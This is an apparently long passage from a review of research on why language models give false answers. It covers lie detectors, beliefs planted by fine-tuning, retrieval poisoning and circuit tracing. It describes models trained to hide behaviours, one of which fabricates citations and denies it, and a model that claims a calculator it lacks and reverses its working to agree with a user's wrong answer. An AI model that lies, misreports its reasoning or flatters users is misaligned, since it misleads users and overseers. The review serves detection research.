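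Huan and colleagues then compared activations from true answers, lies and honest mistakes. The three groups separated, more clearly in deeper layers, and the mistakes lay closer to the true answers than the lies did. Adding a vector that pointed towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt still asked for lies. However, the prompts for lies contained an instruction that the others lacked, so part of the separation may reflect that instruction. The researchers did not measure how well their signal would detect lies.

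### Steady lies and steady mistakes

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one, which excludes honest mistakes and falsehoods copied from training text. Huan and colleagues' measures show how little of this distinction is visible in the answer. They define the probability of a hallucination as 1 minus the probability of a true answer under an ordinary prompt, and the probability of a lie as the same quantity under a prompt that asks for a lie.

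Consistency is unlikely to separate lies from honest errors. A model told to say that Sarteno was born in Turin would probably do so every time, as would one that had memorised the falsehood. If the instruction were merely to give a wrong city, the model might name Turin five times, Milan three times and Venice twice. The entropy of its answers would be 1.03, the same as for an honest model whose guesses had the same spread. How much a liar's answers vary depends on how much choice the instruction leaves. Huan and colleagues did not run this comparison, but the expected result follows from how the score is calculated.

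Follow-up questions are more promising. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* asks the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to its answer, then applies a classifier to the pattern of replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a 50-question version that uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it needs output probabilities but not activations.

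Across 31 open models, their four detectors generally worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. They also trained 13 models to hide something, adapting some designs from a collection made for practising audits. One type of model fabricates academic citations in answers about AI safety and denies doing so when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy on models built on the same base. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

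| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge | Answer and written reasoning | Not given | 0.82 |

The unrelated questions revealed more than the fall to 0.50 suggests. Their AUROC dropped from 0.93 to 0.62, so some information remained, but the threshold no longer suited it. Training may not have caused the drop. When Cooney and colleagues produced one of the hidden behaviours with a prompt instead, the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, which suggests that the method detects this kind of lie poorly however it arises. The judge did best, but the researchers had kept only training examples in which the model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief. This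 gave the judge an obvious advantage because it reads that reasoning.

None of these figures shows that a detector can tell a lie from a mistake. For the prompted lies, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so the honest answers used for comparison were mostly true. The score of 0.85 for these lies therefore means that follow-up questions help separate lies from mostly true answers. A test of whether follow-up questions can identify the cause of a falsehood would have to compare lies with honest errors.

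### False facts trained into a model

Training can also plant a false fact, but the model may not come to believe it. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might only have learned to say it. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of genuine beliefs in seven families of earlier test models, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also warns against assuming that a model holds an inserted belief. An error labeled as the result of a planted belief may therefore have a different cause.

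Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. For each false fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, they gave the original model a prompt designed to be as convincing as possible.

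Prompting and training both produced the false answer, but the resulting beliefs differed under pressure. When the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense, the prompted beliefs weakened substantially, while most of the trained ones barely changed. The trained models also held their position in debates with another model, except on some of the most absurd facts. Applying this pressure requires only a conversation with the model, so behaviour alone helped to distinguish the two planted causes here.

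The trained models usually failed to find the falsehood in a text that agreed with their belief. P(True), in which a model judges its own answer, would probably have trouble with these errors too, although Slocum and colleagues did not test it. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a smaller model, probes trained to find planted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

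With simpler training, a planted falsehood seems to carry over less to indirect questions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matching models on the true capitals. The models trained on false capitals rated the false capital as a likelier direct answer than the true one in 96–100% of cases. Tian and Rizoiu then tested the models with games made up of indirect questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. In each game, a fixed rule used seven replies to choose among eight cities. It chose the false capital in only 3–21% of games, 2–14 percentage points more often than with the truthful models.

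This gap suggests that the false statements had not replaced the true fact everywhere it mattered. But the indirect questions are a rough measure, because false training also made the rule choose other wrong cities more often. In Gemma 2 9B, correct choices fell from 88% to 62%, while choices of the planted capital rose by only 10 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu did not test semantic entropy, and their direct measure compares two candidate answers without sampling any.

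### False documents in the prompt

A falsehood can also come from text supplied with the question. Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, so an attacker who can place a document in the collection can influence the answer. Ren, Luo and colleagues (*When Context Bites*, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B five documents per question and replaced two of them with planted ones. Over ten samples, the answers became more alike and their token probabilities rose, so a detector that measures disagreement between samples would have rated them less suspicious than ordinary answers.

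Inside the model, attention concentrated on the planted documents instead of spreading across all five. A classifier that used this pattern separated attacked from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.83–0.93 on three sets of questions. It also worked when the attack failed to change the answer, so it detects the planted documents rather than the falsehood. Ren and colleagues did not test whether it could distinguish a planted document from other causes of a false answer.

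*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) reports the opposite effect on confidence. Its attacks also altered the prompt, but the models were more uncertain when they gave a wrong answer than when they resisted the attack and gave the right one. The difference may depend on whether the planted text offers convincing evidence or only contradicts a fact the model already knows. False text in the prompt can make a model either more or less confident, so neither a high nor a low score would reliably indicate its presence.

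## Tracing the computation behind a false answer

When researchers have not planted the cause of an error, they have to find it by working backwards from the answer through the model's activations. Two linked studies did this for questions about people or things that a model knows little about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for activity in open models that indicates whether a model can recall facts about a name. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace a false answer that nobody had planted.

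### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the model's activations. Its reconstruction of a vector x is

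x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

where each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. Each feature has a threshold, and any activity below it counts as 0. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.8 stays 0.8. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for every active feature, so only a few features are active at a time.

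Researchers do not specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They label each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most, and the labels are often much coarser than the feature's real behaviour. To test a feature, they can steer the model with αd, a multiple of the feature's direction d.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model family. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5%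 of unknown ones would score 0.75.

The researchers wanted features that worked for any kind of name, so they ranked features by their worst score across the four categories. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top "known" feature responds to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The top "unknown" feature responds to an invented player called Wilson Brown, an invented film called *20 Angry Men* and the misspelt name "Michael Joordan". As expected, 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended activated the "unknown" features more often and the "known" features less.

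The model may have stored facts about some of the "unknown" names but failed to retrieve any of them, which is the kind of failure that Calderon and colleagues measured. It would then get every question about those names wrong, just as if it had never learned the facts. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can be wrong in this way.

The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names in each setting:

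- Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question, in all four categories.
- Removing the direction of that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Amplifying the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly.

In individual examples, the first change also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and the last made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The researchers repeated the steering with ten random features to check for effects that any strong push would have. The pushes were very strong, about twice the length of the activation vector. Steering had similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

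The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In the 2-billion-parameter model, two attention heads, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, copy facts about a name to the position where the model makes its prediction, which is the extraction step that Geva and colleagues described. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the "unknown" feature lowered their attention to the name, even for known names, and amplifying the "known" feature raised it. If the "unknown" feature came on by mistake for Livia Sarteno, the model might fail to retrieve "Genoa" even though it had stored her birthplace. Its answer would look like that of a model that had never learned it.

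The models' answers about whether they knew a name were much less accurate than these features would suggest. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. A detector that relies on the model's self-assessment may therefore miss information in the model's activations.

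### How an attribution graph works

A feature that correlates with unknown names does not show how the model reaches a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that connects features into a diagram of the computation, called an attribution graph. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the blocks' output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the paper's version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, but only on the order of a hundred are active at each token.

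Even with the best transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer test model gave the same top next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded easily predicted tokens. To trace one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the real and predicted activations as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model produced. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output for that prompt.

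With the attention fixed, the features affect one another by simple addition. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Adding up all the contributions to t gives its input, and t is active if that input exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives +3 from features for the chat format, +2 from features for an unfamiliar name and −4 from features for a familiar one. The total is 1, so the feature stays off. Without the −4, the total would be 5 and the feature would be on.

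The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An algorithm keeps only the parts that most affect the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because a copy can produce the same output through different steps. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing features in the original.

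### Refusal by default

Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku added "Pickleball" to complete a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an invented person. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of the apology and found that features related to sport made the model more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

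Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" features, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate this group. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. The Jordan and "known answer" features both inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

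If this account is right, changing these features should turn a refusal into an invented answer, and a correct answer into a refusal. The table gives the most likely first tokens of the one-word answer after each change. The multiples give the size of each change relative to the features' usual activity.

| Question about | Change | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal 99.7% |
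| Batkin | "Can't answer" −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" −20× | Chess 88%, soccer 2% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" +20× | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" +20× | Basketball 99% |

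Most of the results fit the graph. All three changes to the Batkin prompt produced an invented sport, and two of the three changes to the Jordan prompt displaced the right answer. Only the last row doesn't fit, because the graph implies that strong "unknown name" activity should cause a refusal, but it didn't at any strength that left the model working.

### The ImageNet paper and Andrej Karpathy

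Lindsey and colleagues then examined an error that arose without any intervention. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Its answer was "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model responded that it could not confidently name one.

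For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. For Karpathy, the researchers traced the error as follows:

1. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt, though more weakly than Jordan's name did.
2. These features inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model did not refuse.
3. The model then had to name something. Karpathy is known for deep learning, and the ImageNet paper is one of the best-known papers in that field, so it was a plausible guess.

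To test this, they suppressed the "known answer" features in the Karpathy prompt. Activity in the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features rose from at most 16% of its reference level to at least 57%. When they suppressed the "known answer" features at ten times the usual strength, the model apologised instead of naming a paper. When they raised these features fivefold in the Batson prompt, the model described Batson as a researcher but still declined to name a paper. At fifteen times, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

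The model gave a false answer because it recognised the name and treated this as a sign that it could answer. Lindsey and colleagues call the error a "misfire" of the mechanism that turns off refusal. They are unsure whether that mechanism reflects deeper information about the model's knowledge or only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

The model's full reply complicates the case. It first credited Karpathy with the ImageNet paper, then corrected this by attributing the paper mainly to Krizhevsky and Hinton. It then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The model therefore had at least one right answer in its weights. The apology after the intervention still included a claim that Karpathy had written many influential papers and a question about which area the user meant, so even that was not an admission of ignorance.

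### Testing the diagnosis

The comparison with Batson is good evidence that the "known answer" features helped to prevent a refusal, because the two prompts differ only in the name. It is weaker evidence about why the model chose the ImageNet paper. The model could have associated Karpathy with deep learning, as the researchers suggest, or learned the error from a web page that wrongly credits him. The self-correction is evidence against the model having firmly stored a falsehood. It also suggests that the model could recall the right paper but at first chose a more famous one.

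The diagnosis correctly predicted the effects of interventions on both names. This meets the definition of an internal cause, since changing the "known answer" activity would have changed the false answer. But Lindsey and colleagues do not report a comparison with other features pushed equally hard on the Karpathy prompt. Such a control matters because Wang and Veitch made successful edits at random heads. Ferrando and colleagues used random features as a similar control for a related mechanism, but in different models.

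An engineer who accepted this diagnosis would probably make the model more willing to refuse. That would remove the false answer, but also the correct paper that came later in the same reply. If the model had stored the paper but did not retrieve it first, letting it reason before answering might work better, as it did for Calderon and colleagues, although neither study tested this on the question here.

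The "known answer" activity therefore explains why the model answered at all better than it explains which paper it named. A user asking why the model said "Turin" needs both explanations. The same kind of misfire might suppress an "I don't know" response about Sarteno's birthplace, while an association with the city where she conducted supplies the answer.

### Would a consistency detector have caught it?

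Neither Lindsey and colleagues' account of these prompts nor the main text of Ferrando and colleagues' paper reports semantic entropy or any other measure of sampling consistency. These studies therefore don't establish whether the model gave the same wrong answer about Karpathy repeatedly. The question would also be a poor test for semantic entropy because Karpathy has written several papers, so there are several right answers.

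The Batkin prompt is more useful because it has a one-word answer and Lindsey and colleagues published the probabilities. "Chess" was the most likely answer after each of the three changes, but its probability ranged from 39% to 88%. If a detector drew ten samples, all of them would be "chess" about 28% of the time when the researchers had suppressed the "unknown name" features, and about 0.1% of the time when they had raised the "known answer" features instead.

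An output-based detector would thus often respond differently to these changes, although the model had no fact about Batkin's sport in any of them. This doesn't establish that entropy can identify which step went wrong, because the researchers used a different strength for each change, and a stronger change could produce a more concentrated answer wherever they applied it. The safer conclusion is that a model can give an 88% probability to a pure guess once something turns off its refusal.

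### Three ways to arrive at an 8

Some users might hope to find the cause by asking the model to explain its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three arithmetic prompts for which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the digit 8 at a crucial step but used very different computations to produce it.

In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed features for taking a square root and for the fact that the square root of 64 is 8. The model's written steps matched this computation, and its answer was right.

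The second prompt asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down. The model can't work out this cosine directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess. The researchers caution that the model may have done some computation that the graph missed.

The third prompt asked the same question but added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for division by 5 led to 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the number it was supposed to check. Before any intervention, "8" was the most likely next token, at 67%. Suppressing any one of five groups of features on this path made another digit more likely.

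The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. In both cases the model gave a wrong answer with orderly-looking working that did not describe how it had reached the number. This type of explanation could mislead a detector that reads the model's reasoning, such as the judge that Cooney and colleagues tested. The model's explanation can also differ from its computation when the answer is right. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but its graph showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another finding the last digit.

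Varying the prompt and comparing the model's answers could also expose the backward reasoning, without access to its activations. When the researchers changed the user's claimed answer to 1, 2 or 3, the model changed the cosine to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and agreed with the user each time. In the square-root problem, the same changes left its answer at 4. The graph helped the researchers choose which part of the prompt to vary.

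In the case of 3, the model's final answer was correct, but the model presumably reached it by working backward, as it did with the false answers. A detector that perfectly separated true answers from false ones would treat these runs differently, even though the same process produced them.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. The Karpathy case is therefore evidence that this kind of misfire can happen, but not of how many false answers arise this way.

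Several of the gaps matter particularly for hallucinations:

- **Obscure names.** The transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure subjects. Error nodes then dominate the graph, and these have no interpretable meaning and no inputs to trace. Yet obscure subjects are where models are especially likely to hallucinate.
- **Features that are off.** By default, a graph includes only active features, so it cannot explain why a model did *not* refuse. The researchers found the refusal mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown names. Without a suitable second prompt, they might have missed it.
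- **Attention.** Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it shows what information moved but not why the model moved it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had picked out option B, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct.

The graphs' gap in explaining attention would affect a diagnosis of "Turin", because recall depends on attention to the subject's name. If the model stored "Genoa" but its attention heads did not attend to Sarteno's name, the graph might show that the information did not arrive but not why. Ferrando and colleagues' main finding about the mechanism is that the "unknown" feature reduces attention to a name, and these graphs also leave out that sort of effect.

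The large intervention strengths are another reason for caution. Changes of 5 to 20 times the usual activity put the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself, so they may have effects that the features do not have at normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues think they needed such high strengths because they had found only part of the mechanism. The intervention on Jordan may have failed for the same reason, or because the transcoder had learned a connection that the original model does not have. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

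The method is also slow. Each graph explains one output token, and understanding it can take an experienced researcher more than an hour. In the 2025 study, the method could not handle prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Drawing ten samples and computing a semantic-entropy score takes far less work, so tracing is better suited to a few important errors than to checking every answer.

### Replications and extensions

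The two main studies partly support each other. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on open models, and Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder on a commercial model. Both found features for known and unknown names that affect whether the model refuses. But amplifying the "unknown" feature reliably caused refusals in the small Gemma model, while amplifying the "unknown name" features did not do so in Claude. The studies used different features and prompts, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that the same circuit operates in every model.

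Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the tracing method on a much older model, GPT-2 Small, with a task that other researchers had already explained. Given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to 17-something, the model must favour years after 1711 over earlier ones. The transcoder produced interpretable features that promote large numbers. Unlike the neurons in the earlier explanation, some of these features promoted the same years whatever the starting year, so one could favour 62 even after 90. In ordinary text, that feature responded most to the larger years in lists of dates. Goodfire suggests that its behaviour in text and its measured effect on the output may differ because the measurement takes one feature in isolation. The replication is better evidence that the method finds relevant features than that it recovers the exact mechanism,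 and it did not examine hallucinations.

More recent work tries to make the graphs less laborious or applies them to new problems. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups and labels features with less manual work. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs from a small Gemma model to infer whether code written by the model is correct, but skips prompts longer than 550 characters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits facts to locate knowledge within a graph, which could help separate a stored falsehood from a stronger association. It cites a 2026 critique by Lange and colleagues, who argue that the training of cross-layer transcoders rewards unfaithful circuits. If they are right, larger transcoders alone may not solve the problem.

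In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) translate each layer's vector at the final position into the words it most favours, without using transcoders. They then replace the part of the prompt that most supports one word and measure how much the probability of another word falls. In their example, a model with 0.6 billion parameters is given a prompt about a bank beside a river. The early layers favour words about rivers, but later ones increasingly favour words about finance, and the answer is wrong. This resembles a strong association overriding the right answer. However, the paper uses "hallucination" to mean an answer that the prompt doesn't support, which isn't necessarily false about the world.

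Bhatia and colleagues' explanations scored 0.71 for faithfulness on average, against 0.59 for a standard method of causal tracing, on four models with at most about a billion parameters. A language model scored them after reading the prompt, the answer and the explanation, so a high score may partly reflect how plausible the explanation sounds. Bhatia and colleagues state that their method does not break down the model's full computation. It gives a quick account of when an answer went wrong, but confirming that account would still require intervening on the model's activations.

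## Studies that compare behaviour with the internal fault

Finding out whether different internal faults tend to produce different outward behaviour requires thousands of errors, each with a label for the fault and a measure of the behaviour. Tracing answers one at a time is too slow for this. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, using three models that are now old: Llama 2 7B Chat, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B.

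### Two faults in recall

The researchers used about 80,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", each with one correct continuation. They took the model's most likely capitalised token and counted it as a hallucination if the correct answer did not begin with it. Llama 2 answered about half of its retained prompts correctly, and the other two models answered about a quarter of theirs correctly.

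Yu and colleagues wanted to know which step of recall had failed. According to Geva and colleagues, early MLP blocks first enrich the subject's name with related facts, and later attention blocks extract the fact the question asks for. To check the first step, Yu and colleagues used the logit lens, which puts a vector from the middle of the model directly through the final step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They applied it to the output of each MLP block at the last token of the subject's name and noted how highly the correct answer ranked.

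If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama 2), the researchers assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction fault. Otherwise they called it an enrichment fault. Suppose Llama 2 answers "Turin" to a question about Livia Sarteno when the correct answer is "Genoa". If "Genoa" never ranks above 900th in any layer as the model processes her name, the error counts as an enrichment fault. If "Genoa" ranks 40th in some layer, the error counts as an extraction fault.

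Extraction faults made up 77.9% of the errors in Llama 2, 69.8% in Pythia and 32.7% in GPT-J. The cut-off is a convention and uses the best rank from any layer, so some of these errors may be cases in which the model had retrieved nothing useful. If a random token's ranks in different layers were independent, the token would reach the top 1% in at least one layer of a 32-layer model about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Ranks in different layers are related, which lowers this figure, but common names such as "France" probably rank high for many subjects, which raises it.

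The opposite mistake is also possible, because Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens reads early layers poorly and so could miss an answer that was there. They suggest that GPT-J had so many enrichment faults because it lacks general knowledge, but Pythia answered about as many prompts correctly and had less than half GPT-J's share of these faults.

Some of the labels are also wrong simply because the dataset's own answer is wrong. One of the six published examples of an error is the continuation "Russia" for "Vladmir Nabokov was born in". The dataset gives Germany as the correct answer, but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, Russia.

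The researchers then tested the two categories by intervention. They ran each prompt normally and recorded how much more likely the false answer was than the true one. Then they added random noise to the vector that represents the subject's name before the first layer, and kept the noise that moved the model towards the true answer. They swapped the output of one component between the two runs and measured how much this changed the relative likelihood of the two answers. The largest effects came from lower MLP blocks at the subject's name in enrichment faults, and from upper attention blocks at the last position in extraction faults.

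This is fairly good evidence that the two groups differ internally, because the researchers had not used the intervention to sort them. But the noisy runs were a poor substitute for a truthful model, because on average they still favoured the false answer. The noise lowered the average logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities from 11.7 to 2.3, so the false answer went from roughly 120,000 times as likely as the true one to ten times. The effects are also averages over each group, so they don't show which component caused any particular error.

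### The outward signs

Yu and colleagues also compared the groups on features that they call external. The table gives the averages over the three models.

| Feature | Enrichment faults | Extraction faults | What is needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 | Input vectors and the true answer |
| Association of subject with false answer | 0.81 | 1.69 | Input vectors |
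| Robustness of the false answer to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 | Noise in the input vectors, and the true answer |
| Entropy of the next token | 4.54 | 4.76 | Output probabilities |

The association score is the dot product of the subject's and the answer's input vectors. Subjects had stronger associations with both the true and the false answer in extraction faults than in enrichment faults. For example, Llama 2 completed "Darrell Nulisch originates from" with Chicago instead of Dallas, an error similar to answering "Chicago" for Barack Obama. In enrichment faults, the answer often had little to do with the subject. For instance, Llama 2 gave Japan as the origin of mantecadas, a Spanish pastry. In both groups, though, the subject had a stronger association with the false answer than with the true one, so a strong association with the false answer is not unique to extraction faults.

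Robustness is the share of noise samples that failed to make the model prefer the true answer. It was 86% for enrichment faults and 45% for extraction faults. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction fault the model has already retrieved the right answer and is one step away from giving it. That is plausible, but noise that garbles a name would also weaken any false association with it.

Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain in enrichment faults, as one would expect if the models lacked the knowledge. But in their table, entropy is slightly lower for those faults, which would mean the models were more certain. Either the text or the table must be wrong, though the difference is small.

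The level of the entropy matters more here than the difference. An entropy of 4.54 is equivalent to an even choice among about 94 tokens with natural logarithms, or about 23 tokens with base 2. Some of that spread may come from different ways to continue the sentence, but the typical error in this study was far from a confident falsehood.

Yu and colleagues publish neither the spread within each group nor the accuracy of a classifier, so it is unknown how much the groups overlap or how well these signs could classify a single error. For robustness, the averages alone are enough to calculate a minimum accuracy. Robustness is a share between 0 and 1, and the two group averages differ by 0.41, so there must be a threshold where the percentage of errors above it is at least 41 points higher in one group than in the other. Sorting errors at that threshold would give a balanced accuracy of at least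 (1 + 0.41)/2, or about 0.70. The averages are equally compatible with perfect separation.

No useful minimum exists for entropy. If both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.22 would give an AUROC of about 0.56 for telling one fault from the other. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC would be about 0.94, but a spread that narrow seems unlikely across tens of thousands of different prompts.

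Entropy is also the only feature in the table that an output-based detector could use. Robustness, the promising feature, requires access to the model's input vectors and knowledge of the correct answer. A user who can't add noise to those vectors could try disturbing the prompt instead.

### A test of knowledge from outside

Simhi and colleagues sort errors by disturbing the prompt in *HACK*, which covers newer models. They name their four classes, formed by knowledge and certainty, as follows:

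| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A detector such as semantic entropy can help to choose the column. To choose the row, the researchers use their test of knowledge, in which the model attempts each question six times, with three worked examples before the question. Llama 3.1 8B was right every time on 66% of the questions from TriviaQA and 31% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. It was wrong every time on 31% of the TriviaQA questions and 64% of those from Natural Questions. The researchers discarded the few questions that it answered correctly on only some attempts.

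The next step keeps the question but changes the text before it. Some of the new introductions are suspicious, like the story about Alice and the weaker student Bob, but others are harmless. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Between 4% and 14% of the known questions produced an error with the new prompts, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Some of these errors may not be due to the introductions, because the new prompts also contained only one worked example.

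The row labels are fairly stable. When Simhi and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings, pairs of settings gave the same label for 92–94% of questions on average. Removing the worked examples lowered this agreement to about 80%, so the label "known" depends partly on how the researcher prompts the model.

They then measured certainty on the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, and between 9% and 43% of these counted as certain. Such errors are uncommon, so certain errors make up a much smaller share of all known questions. For the base version of Mistral 7B, about 5% of the known TriviaQA questions produced an error under realistic introductions, and about 18% of errors of this type were certain as judged by token probability. That is roughly one certain error per hundred known questions. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives nearly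 four per hundred. These figures are approximate because the two percentages in each calculation come from slightly different sets of questions.

### Steering as a check on knowledge

The row labels are based only on behaviour, so Simhi and colleagues checked them by steering the model. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the correct fact. The table shows the share of errors that steering corrected under the realistic introductions.

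| Model | TriviaQA, known | TriviaQA, unknown | Natural Questions, known | Natural Questions, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.2% | 4.7% | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 4.9% | 19.0% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 23.2% | 5.3% |

The researchers report that steering corrected up to 22% of errors where the model had the knowledge and under 8% where it did not, although the largest figure here is slightly above 22%. The gap appears for every model and every type of introduction, but it is sometimes small. For Gemma on Natural Questions with the Alice and Bob story, for example, steering corrected 7.3% of errors on known questions and 4.9% on unknown ones.

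If steering fails to correct a single error, that is only weak evidence that the question was unknown. In a group of Llama's TriviaQA errors, half on known and half on unknown questions, the probability that an error is on a known question rises from 50% to 76% if steering corrects it. If steering doesn't correct it, which is much more common, the probability falls only to 47%.

Steering is an imperfect measure of knowledge. When it moves the model off "Turin", the model will sometimes say "Genoa" by luck, because there are only a handful of large Italian cities to choose from. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would show how often that happens. The two groups of questions also received different steering vectors, one computed from errors on known questions and the other from errors on unknown ones, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect a better vector rather than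 more knowledge. Using a single vector for both groups would settle this.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since lucky corrections would have to be about three times as common on known questions across models. A second difficulty is that the model may have stored the right answer for some errors labelled "unknown". On TriviaQA, steering corrected 4.9% of Llama's "unknown" errors and 15.8% of its errors on known questions. If every correction required a stored fact, and steering worked as well on hidden facts as on familiar ones, these rates would imply that Llama had the right answer for about 31% of the "unknown" errors.

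Simhi and colleagues concede that a model may store a fact but consistently fail to produce it, and that their test would misclassify such a case. The test therefore supports only the weaker claim that the model can easily produce the right answer for one group of rows, while for the other the answer is either absent or hard to retrieve.

### Which changes to the question are informative

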